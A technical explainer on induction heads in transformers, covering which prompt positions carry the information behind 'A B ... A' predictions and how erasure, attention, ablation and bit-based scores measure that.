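# Measuring which prompt positions carry the information behind induction in transformers

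## Induction and what it means for a position to carry information

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in most current language models. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each position in the prompt, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Transformers learn induction during training. After a prompt of the form "A B ... A", they predict B because B followed A earlier. A and B can be any tokens, and induction works even on strings of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

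Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the components responsible for induction might produce most of in-context learning, the general improvement in a model's predictions as its prompt gets longer. They rated their evidence as strong and causal in small, simplified models but only correlational in large ones.

A narrower question is which earlier tokens made the model complete the pattern. The answer can depend on whether a researcher looks at the input, the internal states or the attention weights, because the model moves information between positions before using it.

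### The circuit on one surname

If a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", the prompt "Mr Dursley and Mrs Durs" has eight tokens: Mr, D, urs, ley, and, Mrs, D, urs. A model that performs induction will predict "ley" next. The query token is the "urs" at position 8, from which the model makes its prediction. The match token is the "urs" at position 3, which the query token repeats. The source token is the "ley" at position 4, which the model copies. A token's role depends on which prediction the model is making. When the "D" at position 7 was the latest token, the "urs" at position 3 was the source token.

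Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how small transformers do this, using among other texts the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Their account starts from the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each position. It begins as an encoding of the token there, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

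$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what that layer's feed-forward block adds. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so only attention heads move information between positions. If position 4 contains information about the earlier "urs", an attention head moved it there.

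An attention head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and each earlier one, then turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

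Induction takes two such heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, attends from position 4 to position 3 and writes the identity of "urs" into the stream at position 4. (It does the same at every position, so position 5 receives "ley".) *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a mark on B's position, identifying it as the token that comes after A. The second, the induction head, forms a query from "urs" at position 8. The best-fitting key is at position 4, because the first head left the mark of "urs" there. The induction head attends to position 4, picks up "ley", and adds it to the stream at position 8. That raises the logit of "ley", the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

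One layer would not be enough for induction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that B and the second A initially share no information, so a head at the second A cannot pick out B until the first layer gives the two positions some information in common.

A little algebra shows which token does which job. Leave out normalisation, positional information and feed-forward blocks, and let the previous-token head put all its weight one position back. Write $e$ for a token's initial encoding and $P$ for the linear map that the previous-token head applies. When the induction head runs, the stream at position 4 is $e_{ley} + P e_{urs}$. If $M$ is the matrix with which the induction head compares queries and keys, the part of its score for position 4 that comes from the query token is

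$$e_{urs}^{\top} M e_{ley} + e_{urs}^{\top} M P\, e_{urs}$$

The first term compares the query token with the source token, and the second compares it with the token before the source, called the match token. An induction head uses the second term to attend to the source token, which it then copies. Olsson and colleagues call information about the source token "quite irrelevant" to where the head attends, but stress that this token matters a great deal for what the head outputs.

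The information from an input token can be held at a different position from the token itself. Changing the input at position 3 from "urs" to "cat" makes the circuit fail, because the key at position 4 no longer matches. But overwriting the residual stream at position 3 after the previous-token head has run doesn't stop this simplified circuit from producing "ley", because everything it needs from the match token is now at position 4.

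The vector at position 4 has room for both pieces. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a head typically works in 64 or 128. Heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream, and what they write stays there until another component removes it. Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to the usual "embedding" partly because they believe the vector at one position often has space reserved for information about other tokens.

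The route can also differ between models. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism. An earlier head at the query position attends to the match token and copies its location, rather than its identity, into the stream at the query position. The induction head then shifts that location forward by one and attends there. The match, source and query tokens and the output are the same as before, but the information derived from the match token is now stored at position 8 instead of position 4. An experiment that only changed input tokens could not distinguish the two mechanisms.

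The post *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that the two-head circuit is only the minimal version. Some induction heads match on more than one preceding token, and for these the two "D"s in the example would matter. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) adds that models can also copy a word like "Dursley" as a unit instead of token by token. The parameter-level account comes from small models without feed-forward blocks, although Elhage and colleagues report that many induction heads in large models work on the same basis.

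### Input, internal state and attention

"Which positions carry the information?" can mean three things: which input tokens the output depends on, which positions' internal states hold what the prediction needs, or which positions a head attends to. The answers below describe the minimal circuit just before the induction head runs.

| Position | Does the output depend on this input token? | Does the internal state here hold something the prediction needs? | Does the induction head attend here from position 8? |
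|---|---|---|---|
| 3, "urs" (match token) | Yes | No longer | Hardly |
| 4, "ley" (source token) | Yes | Yes: "ley", and the mark of "urs" | Yes |
| 8, "urs" (query token) | Yes | Yes: "urs" | Hardly |
| All others | No | No | Hardly |

Token erasure addresses the input column by removing, replacing or hiding one prompt token and recording how the prediction changes. (It differs from the erasure effect, in which a model itself loses readable information about the separate tokens of a word.) Input attribution methods, such as SHAP and gradient-based saliency maps, also score input tokens by their influence, often with less compute. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that none of them shows how the model processes the tokens it depends on.

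Gradient methods in particular work poorly on induction. Elhage and colleagues observe that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in the key there barely alters the attention weight, so a gradient method can give almost no credit to the match token, which is the token before the attended one. By the formula for attention weights, a position's weight $a$ changes at the rate $a(1-a)$ as its score changes. This rate is 0.25 at $a = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $a = 0.99$. As the weight approaches 1, the gradient therefore gives the match token less credit, even though replacing that token would break the prediction.

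The simplest tool for studying internal states is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the residual stream. In the minimal circuit, a good probe at position 4 could recover "urs". That would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to intervene inside the model. They can delete a state and see whether the behaviour disappears, which tests whether the state is necessary. They can also copy the state into a run on a prompt that lacks the information and see whether the behaviour appears, which tests whether the state is sufficient.

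Any answer about internal states must also specify a layer. At the start, information about the match token is only at position 3. After the previous-token head runs, there is a copy at position 4. Once the induction head has written its output, information about "ley" is at position 8, and the model computes its final probabilities from that position alone. Because transformers produce output this way, the information behind any next-token prediction is at a single position if measured late enough.

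Attention weights are the easiest of the three to obtain, since the model computes them anyway. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* displays them for the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", where one head attends to the latest earlier "ley". This correctly identifies the source token but not the match token. Weights can also be large at positions that contribute little to the head's output. When an induction head finds no earlier copy of the current token, it attends to the first token in the prompt, which has no useful effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at that position to show how much the head moves from there. They conclude that an induction head's raw attention pattern is very informative about the head itself but misleading about the circuit, because it leaves out the previous-token head that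 the rest of the circuit depends on.

The effect of swapping a token also depends on what is held fixed. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once to record its attention weights and then again with those weights frozen. In the minimal circuit, the match token affects the prediction only through the attention weights, so the model would still predict "ley" if the match token were swapped during the second run, but not if it were swapped in an ordinary run.

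### Measuring in bits

Measuring how much a prediction changed requires a scale, and the usual ones come from information theory. The numbers below are idealised examples, not experimental results.

Surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/8 gives a surprisal of 3 bits. If a model gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, the surprisal is about 15.6 bits, and using induction to put a probability of 0.9 on the right token reduces it to 0.15 bits.

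Entropy is the average surprisal expected before seeing the token. If the three possible tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 2 bits and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Entropy is higher when the token is more uncertain, and zero when it is certain.

The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. Suppose the source token is equally likely to be any of eight tokens and the next token always repeats it. The next token's entropy is 3 bits before the source token is known and zero afterwards, so the mutual information is 3 bits. If the next token repeats the source only half the time and is otherwise drawn at random from the same eight tokens, the mutual information falls to 0.78 bits, well under half. Mutual information is defined over a population of prompts, so it can't be measured on a single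 prompt.

An induction circuit can depend on a position that, on its own, carries no information about the next token. In a prompt of random tokens, the identity of the match token alone has zero mutual information with the next token, but the circuit needs the match token to locate the answer. Barez and colleagues note more generally that information-theoretic quantities describe what a representation encodes and do not directly establish a causal mechanism.

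Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Let $P$ be the model's prediction on the intact prompt, with 0.8 on "ley" and 0.2 on one alternative, and let $Q$ be its prediction after an erasure, with 0.5 on each. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is 0.28 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.32 bits, so the order needs to be stated. The surprisal of "ley" rises by 0.68 bits. KL divergence reflects any change in the probabilities, including changes among wrong answers that leave the surprisal of "ley" the same.

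### One prediction or a whole prompt

Once every position has a score, we can check whether the information is uniform (spread evenly over the prompt) or concentrated at a few positions. Each prediction the model makes along the prompt has its own list of scores, so the result for a whole prompt depends on how we combine the lists.

In a prompt of 100 different random tokens followed by an exact repeat, induction can make 99 predictions within the second copy. Assuming the minimal circuit, each prediction depends on three positions: a query token, a match token and a source token. All three move one step to the right with each prediction. Across the 99 predictions, 199 of the 200 positions contribute, and nearly every position in the first copy contributes twice, once as a source token and once as a match token. The combined profile is therefore almost flat, even though each prediction depends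 on only three positions.

Averaging over prompts can flatten a profile in the same way if the match token falls in a different place each time. Here, measuring the spread of each prediction and then averaging would give three positions, while averaging the scores first would give nearly two hundred for the same model and prompt.

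## Choosing prompts and a score that isolate induction

Position scores describe induction only if the model used induction to make its prediction. In "Mr Dursley and Mrs Durs", a model might predict "ley" because the surname was common in its training data, and erasing the earlier "Dursley" would then change little. The prompt therefore has to be one the model can't complete from its training data alone, and the score has to measure what the earlier tokens contribute to the prediction.

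### Three kinds of prompt

The most common test is a string of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model can only guess the tokens in the first copy, but it can predict nearly all of the second by induction. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on such strings, which rules out simpler heads that attend to any earlier token that could plausibly come next. The test also takes little compute, since one run gives many predictions.

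Repeating a string introduces two confounds. First, if the string has 50 tokens, the source token is always 49 positions before the query token. A head that always attended 49 positions back, regardless of the token there, would look like an induction head, so the length of the string needs to vary. Second, by the tenth token of the second copy, the nine tokens before it also match the first copy. Some heads use those extra matches, so a repeated string doesn't isolate the effect of a single matching token. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, reports that induction heads in his two-layer models also complete "A B C ... A B" with C. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in the same layer, one that does standard induction and one that matches longer prefixes.

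A planted-pair prompt contains unrelated tokens, then "A B", then more unrelated tokens, then A. Only one earlier token matches the final A, and the experimenter chooses how far back it is and where in the prompt the pair sits. The pair's position may itself affect the result. This is the clearest prompt for an erasure profile because the match, source and query tokens each occupy one known position. However, each run gives only one prediction, and heads that need a longer match may barely respond. The filler must not contain A or B, and if it is ordinary prose, the model will favor some tokens after A for reasons unrelated to the pair.

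Natural text is the only one of the three that shows what induction does in ordinary use. Researchers usually filter it for places where induction should help, as the causal scrubbing study did. Natural text also gives researchers the least control. The model may predict B from what it learned in training, or copy it as part of a whole word. A may also have occurred several times with different continuations. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, asks whether an induction head should then attend to all of these occurrences, only the latest, or the one whose preceding context fits best.

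Filtering for places where induction helps also biases the sample. Olsson and colleagues tracked how well a model predicted individual tokens in the opening of Harry Potter during the short period of training when induction heads form. The model became much better at predicting the last token of a repeated "The Dursleys". It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A filter that drops cases like "Mrs Potter" will make induction look more helpful than it is on text in general.

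### Scoring the prediction

The simplest score is the log-probability of the source token, which is its surprisal with the sign reversed. It reflects competition from every other token, because the probabilities sum to one. But it changes little near certainty. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.14 bits, even though the combined probability of all other tokens falls tenfold.

The logit difference compares B with one chosen alternative, C. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a common total, and the total cancels:

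$$z_B - z_C = \ln \frac{P(B)}{P(C)}$$

A good choice for C is another token from the prompt, so that a general tendency to repeat prompt tokens raises the logits of both B and C and cancels out in the difference. The logit difference can fall either because B's logit fell or because C's rose.

KL divergence from the intact prediction needs no chosen target, but it also picks up changes unrelated to B.

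The three measures can give different results for the same erasure. Suppose, in an idealised example, that the intact prompt gives probabilities of 0.8 to B, 0.01 to C and 0.19 to a third token, and that an erasure changes these to 0.4, 0.005 and 0.595. The log-probability of B falls by 1 bit, and the KL divergence is 0.50 bits. The logit difference between B and C doesn't change, because both probabilities halve. An experimenter who reported only the logit difference would conclude that the erased position didn't matter.

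Log-probabilities and logit differences also need a baseline. A surprisal of 3 bits is excellent for a random token but may be poor for "ley" after "Durs". Even for random tokens, a uniform guess over the vocabulary is a crude baseline, because a model can favour common tokens or tokens already in the prompt. A better baseline is the model's score on a prompt with the same tokens in a different order.

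### Induction strength

A measure called induction strength uses this kind of baseline. The experimenter who introduced it built prompts from 10 random tokens, then A and B, then 10 more random tokens and a final A. The control shuffled everything except the final A. Induction strength is the difference in the log odds of B between the two versions:

$$S = \log \frac{P_{\text{intact}}(B)}{1 - P_{\text{intact}}(B)} - \log \frac{P_{\text{shuffled}}(B)}{1 - P_{\text{shuffled}}(B)}$$

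If B has a probability of 1/2 in the intact prompt and 1/1000 in the shuffled one, its log odds are 0 and about −10 bits, so the induction strength is about 10 bits. Log odds keep rising near certainty, and going from a probability of 0.9 to 0.99 adds 3.5 bits. Because both prompts contain the same tokens, any tendency to repeat them regardless of order cancels out.

The control has two weaknesses. With 22 tokens to shuffle, B lands directly after A by chance in about one of every 22 shuffles, and those cases should be thrown out. More seriously, the shuffled prompt still contains the earlier A, now usually followed by some other token, which an induction head will promote instead. Suppose that token takes 90% of the probability and the rest shrink tenfold. The log odds of B then fall about 3.3 bits below what they would be with no earlier A. Induction strength therefore adds the amount by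 which induction raises B's log odds in the intact prompt to the amount by which it lowers them in the shuffled one. A second baseline, with no earlier A, would separate the two effects.

The experiment used a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks. For each of the first 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the experimenter averaged induction strength over 256 prompts with that token as A, and over another 256 with it as B. Strength was quite high for almost every token, but it varied a lot between tokens, about as much for A as for B. This counts against the explanation that the model loses detail when it compresses B through the few dozen dimensions of an attention head, because strength should then vary more with the choice of B.

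Tokens whose output vectors were close to B's also showed induction, with strengths roughly halfway between B's and those of random tokens. So replacing a match token both breaks the match and introduces a token to which induction may respond more or less strongly. Experiments on positions need many different tokens, and the same ones in every condition.

### Scoring a head

To connect a prediction to the circuit, researchers first have to find the induction heads. They usually take a string of $L$ random tokens, repeat it once, and measure how much attention each head pays from each query token to its source token. If $a^{h}_{q \to k}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $k$ from position $q$, the score is

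$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} a^{h}_{(L+i) \to (i+1)}$$

averaged over many strings. It runs from 0 to 1, and papers call it either the induction score or the prefix-matching score.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used 50 random tokens repeated four times, excluded the 4% most and least common tokens, and averaged scores over five strings. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 attention heads (roughly 30) scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

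Their procedure came from *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), whose algorithm adds up the attention to the source tokens in all earlier copies. By the fourth copy there are three source tokens, and a head that splits its attention evenly among them scores as high as a head that attends to only one. A single repeat avoids this because it leaves only one source token, which matters if the goal is to measure how many positions carry the information.

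A score's name is also not a reliable guide to what it measures. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines the "prefix matching score" as the attention from the later A to the earlier A (the match token), so an ideal induction head would score zero. Sabry and Belz (2025) call the same quantity an anti-induction score in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*.

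An induction head has to attend to the source token and also raise that token's logit, which the copying score measures. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, checked for copying by taking the dot product of a head's output with the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of B. A head can attend to the source token reliably without raising its logit much. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copied text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head, which helped with translation, had a higher prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. They guess that later layers process the translation head's output further.

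A head score therefore finds candidate heads, but it doesn't measure how much a position matters. Like the attention weights it averages, it doesn't count the match token's contribution. It also covers one head at a time, while the prediction combines the outputs of many. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that most of GPT-2 small's "name mover" heads, which copy names in ordinary sentences, also affect the logit of the next token on repeated random strings, some of them negatively.

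Scherlis tested how much of an induction head's usefulness an idealised attention pattern could reproduce. He replaced the head's attention scores with a simple rule for attending to the first token and to exact "A B ... A" matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving a quarter unexplained even in a two-layer model.

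### High scores without dependence

Sabry and Belz asked whether a model with stronger induction heads also depends on them more. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute for all models of the same size. They trained some only on natural text and others also on short copying exercises, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. The exercises were frequent early in training and tapered off to zero. In the two smaller sizes, they made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network.

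They then disabled the highest-scoring induction heads and tested the models on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item, with ten worked examples in the prompt. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the change in average task score.

| Model size | Natural text only: induction heads disabled | Natural text only: random heads disabled | With copying exercises: induction heads disabled | With copying exercises: random heads disabled |
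|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing the induction heads reduced performance more in the model trained only on natural text than in the model also trained on the exercises. Sabry and Belz conclude that the exercises produced induction heads that were easy to detect but redundant.

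The numbers support a weaker conclusion, that head scores are a poor guide to how much a model will lose without those heads. Disabling random heads improved one model by 17%, so the noise is large. Measured against the random-head control, the ordering reverses at 0.5 billion parameters, where the natural-text model lost 10.4 points and the other lost 14.1. The selection rule was also loose. It took the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, which in these models meant one head per layer. By their own count, only 3 of the 12 heads selected in the smallest natural-text model had a positive induction score. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had both the higher early peaks in induction score and the greater dependence, so the two measures agreed there.

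A head can also have a high induction score but matter for another reason. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The two groups barely overlapped, but in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score. Disabling induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by example. When Yin and Steinhardt left enabled those that were also among the top function-vector heads, disabling the rest reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads in models above 1 billion parameters.

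Other tasks do depend on induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B on recognising four-letter sequences that repeat a pair, such as "X H X H". With ten examples, its accuracy was 91.3%. Disabling the top 1% of heads by prefix-matching score cut this to 59.7%, close to chance, while disabling random heads in the same layers left it at 85.9%. When they instead blocked only the top heads' attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one, accuracy was 65.3%, so most of the loss came from the induction pattern itself rather than from other functions those heads might have.

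Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, removed or duplicated the training samples that most influenced induction heads in models of 14 to 160 million parameters. In-context learning changed along with the heads. This supports a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning in small models, although the same samples could have affected both separately.

None of these experiments measured dependence on induction heads for the literal "A B ... A" prediction, so that needs its own test.

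On ordinary text, heads also do things that a narrow test misses. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for viewing attention heads across a broad sample of text and used it on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. They computed the induction score on a standard dataset instead of random strings. Heads in early layers often copied literally. Heads in middle layers often did a looser form of induction, which the score misses because it counts only exact token repeats. For example, a filter for repeated tokens would not select the text in which one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the "ee" sound, and then promoted another line break.

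Luger and colleagues also re-examined a head that earlier work had described as tracking the width of a line of text. They found that it also links the two pieces of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. If an induction head has other functions like these, disabling it could harm predictions on natural text for reasons unrelated to induction. Random strings contain few of the patterns that most such functions depend on, so it makes sense to run the disabling control on them first.

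### A working protocol

No single study sets out the following procedure. It combines the choices above, and the numbers are starting points.

1. Draw about 50 different random tokens, leaving out special tokens and the most and least common 4%, and repeat the string once. Vary the length between roughly 40 and 60, so that the source token isn't always the same distance back. Check the main result on planted pairs, where only one token matches.

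2. Use around 1,000 strings, as Yin and Steinhardt did for their head scores. Five were enough for Crosbie and Shutova to find heads, but effects on the prediction vary more because induction strength differs so much between tokens. If the standard deviation between strings were 2 bits, the standard error would be 0.9 bits with 5 strings and 0.06 with 1,000. Count strings and not predictions, because the predictions within a string share tokens.

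3. Begin every prompt with the same start-of-text token, never erase it, and leave it out of the profile. Induction heads attend to the first position when they find no match, so erasing it could disturb them without removing any information about B.

4. For the control, shuffle the first copy and keep the second as it is. A shuffle leaves about one pair in its original order on average, and the prediction for that pair should be dropped. Run another version whose first copy shares no tokens with the second, to separate the help that induction gives from the harm it does in the shuffled prompt. Record the log-probability and log odds of the source token in every version, and the KL divergence from the intact prediction.

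5. Repeat everything with the induction heads disabled. Choose the heads on separate strings, by a fixed score such as 0.3 and not by a fixed share of each layer. Replace each head's output with its average over other prompts, which is less likely than a zero to put the model in a state it never normally reaches. Then do the same with an equal number of random heads from the same layers. If a position's effect disappears only when the induction heads are disabled, it depended on those heads. If it survives, the model has another route from that position to the prediction.

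In the last step, the result depends on how heads are disabled. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which removes a head's effect on what later heads output but keeps its effect on where they attend. In the minimal circuit, the previous-token head works entirely by directing the induction head's attention, so this method would make it look useless. A full ablation would show that the head matters, because it removes both effects.

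## Erasing tokens from the prompt

The most direct way to find out whether a prediction depends on a token is to take the token away and run the model again. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed this as a general method for studying neural networks. If erasing something harms the prediction, the model was relying on it, and if the prediction improves, it was misleading the model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) puts the measurement in one formula:

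$$T(\mathcal{M}, x, \tilde{x}) = d\big(\mathcal{M}(x),\ \mathcal{M}(x \setminus \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $x$ is the prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the set of erased tokens, and $d$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The formula doesn't specify how to remove a token. A transformer can't leave a position empty, so either something else takes the token's place or the later tokens move up. Either change can affect the prediction for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

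### The procedure

The steps are easiest to follow for a planted-pair prompt, which has one prediction to score.

1. Run the model on the intact prompt and record the log-probability of B at the query token.

2. Erase one position, leave every other token as it was, and run the model again. Record the log-probability of the original B, even if the source token was the one erased.

3. Subtract the second log-probability from the first. With $x^{(i)}$ for the prompt with position $i$ erased, the effect of that position in bits is

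$$\delta_i = \log_2 P(B \mid x) - \log_2 P(B \mid x^{(i)})$$

This is the rise in B's surprisal. Keep the sign, because some erasures make B more likely.

4. Put the token back and repeat for every other position except the start-of-text token. A prompt with 100 erasable positions takes 101 runs, so 1,000 such prompts take about 100,000. The runs are independent, so a GPU can process many at once.

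5. Average over prompts. If the pair sits in a different place in each prompt, line the profiles up on the source token first, or the average will smear the peaks.

6. Plot the averaged erasure profile next to a control profile.

For a repeated string, each run gives a score for every prediction in the second copy. These scores form a grid with a row for each erased position and a column for each prediction.

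The control has to show how much damage an erasure does when there is nothing to copy. *Induction Meets Biology*, a 2026 study of how protein models detect repeats, has a good design for this. The model ESM-3 filled in hidden amino acids in one copy of a repeated segment while the other copy stayed visible. The experimenters corrupted the visible copy and, separately, an unrelated segment at the same distance on the other side. Corrupting the copy did far more harm than corrupting the unrelated segment. Replacing half of the copy with dissimilar amino acids was nearly as harmful as replacing all of it.

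A left-to-right language model's prediction at the query token doesn't depend on later tokens, so erasing those tokens can't serve as a control. The equivalent control is a second set of prompts in which two unrelated tokens replace "A B" and the same positions are erased. Any effect that remains in this set comes from disturbing the prompt, not from induction.

Experimenters should make erasures in the list of tokens, not in the text. If they cut "urs" out of "Dursley" and then tokenize the result, the remaining letters may form different tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this problem in DNA models. Replacing one letter at a time with "N" changed the number of tokens in DNABERT-2, whose tokenizer merges letters into longer pieces, but not in HyenaDNA, which reads single letters. DNABERT-2's score therefore reflected both the lost evidence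 and the changed segmentation.

Even a clean profile shows only the effect of each erasure on its own. If "A B" occurs twice in the prompt, erasing either copy may not change the prediction, because the other copy still supplies B.

Researchers have used the same procedure to test whether prompt tokens matter equally in other tasks. In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) studied five-token prompts written by AutoPrompt, an algorithm that searches for the tokens that best elicit a fact, such as a person's place of birth. They deleted each token in turn and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. For prompts made with the model BERT, deleting the last token did by far the most damage. Prompts made with both BERT and another model, T5, also relied most on their final tokens, but less heavily.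 *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) replaced tokens in such prompts for Pythia, a family of left-to-right models, and measured how much the continuation changed. Most replacements changed it a lot, but at every position except the last, a sizeable share had no effect.

Neither experiment tested induction. AutoPrompt chooses tokens for their effect on the model, so an uneven profile may reflect how the algorithm builds prompts.

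### What else each method changes

Take a planted-pair prompt that contains "x A B y" and ends in A, where x and y are filler.

Replacing a token with a random token C leaves the prompt's length and its other tokens unchanged. If C replaces the match token, the query token has nothing to match, so the model can't predict the next token by induction. If C replaces the source token, the induction head still attends to the same position but copies C. The replacement should be a token that isn't already in the prompt, because another A would create a new match.

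Deleting a token moves every later token one position earlier. Deleting the source token puts y directly after A, so the model copies y. In a repeated string, deleting any token between the source and query tokens also brings them one position closer together. The minimal circuit doesn't use that distance, but a head that attends a fixed number of positions back would miss the source token, and the profile would show effects at positions that carry no information about B. Deleting the query token makes the model predict from the token before it. In a repeated string, that token also appears earlier, followed by A, so the model confidently predicts A.

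Hiding a position from attention keeps the tokens unchanged but prevents other positions from attending to it. The usual method sets its attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero and scales up the other weights so that they sum to one. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, used this method to compare the influence of system, user and assistant messages in a chat. Every version of the prompt kept the same token sequence, so they could process all of them in one batch. They caution that a change in the output can reflect prompt length, position or redistributed attention as well as the influence of the message.

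Redistribution can change which token the induction head copies. If the source token is hidden, the previous-token head at y can no longer attend one position back. If its scores fall off gradually with distance, most of its weight will move to A, two positions back. The previous-token head would then mark y as the token after A, and the induction head would copy y, as it does after a deletion.

Hiding tokens also can't erase the query token. The model predicts from the query token's own residual stream, which contains that token's encoding whether or not other positions can read it. A profile made by hiding tokens therefore shows almost no effect at the query position, even though the prediction depends on it completely.

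The experimenter also has to decide which later positions can no longer attend to the erased token. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets attention weights to zero only for the token being generated. In the minimal circuit, blocking attention from the query token to the match token would have no effect, because the previous-token head has already written A's identity into the source position. To erase a token, the experimenter must hide it from every later position in every layer.

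Shrinking a token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, also keeps the number and order of tokens in the prompt. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) notes that multiplying an embedding by a number such as 0.25 changes its length but not its direction. Most current transformers normalise the length of each vector before attention, so the first layer receives almost the same input when an embedding is shrunk to a quarter of its usual length. Partial shrinkage is therefore a poor substitute for removal in these models, because the token's identity disappears only when the vector reaches zero.

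### The same circuit in bits

An idealised calculation shows how much the choice of method can matter. The model in this example has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. When induction works, it gives a probability of 0.9 to the token it copies and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining 49,999. It gives every token the same probability when induction has nothing to match.

On the intact prompt, the surprisal of B is $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits. Replacing the match token reduces the model's prediction to chance and raises the surprisal to $\log_2 50{,}000 = 15.61$ bits, an increase of about 15.5 bits.

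Replacing the source token with C makes the model assign C a probability of 0.9. B now shares the remaining 0.1 equally with the other 49,998 tokens, so its probability is about one in 500,000, a tenth of what it would get by chance. Its surprisal is 18.93 bits, about 18.8 bits higher than with the original prompt.

The source token appears to be worth 3.3 bits more than the match token, but without either one the model knows nothing about B. The extra cost comes from the model's confidence in C, which the experimenter supplied. If the model gives probability $p$ to whatever it copies, the gap is

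$$\log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$$

to a very close approximation. It is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 3.3 bits at 0.9 and 6.6 bits at 0.99, so the error grows as the model gets better at induction.

The table extends the calculation to the other methods, for a planted-pair prompt and the minimal circuit. It assumes that the attention a hidden position would have received spreads over the other positions without affecting the result.

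| Method | Match token | Source token | Query token | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a random token | 15.5 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Delete | 15.5 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Replace with a mask or padding token | 15.5 | 15.5 to 18.8 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Hide from attention | 15.5 | 15.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrink the embedding to zero | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 0 |

Replacing a token with a mask or padding token raises the loss by 15.5 to 18.8 bits, depending on how much probability the model gives the replacement. The increase is 18.8 bits if the model copies the replacement with the same probability as it would any other token. If the model never predicts the replacement, that probability goes back to the rest of the vocabulary and the increase is 15.5 bits.

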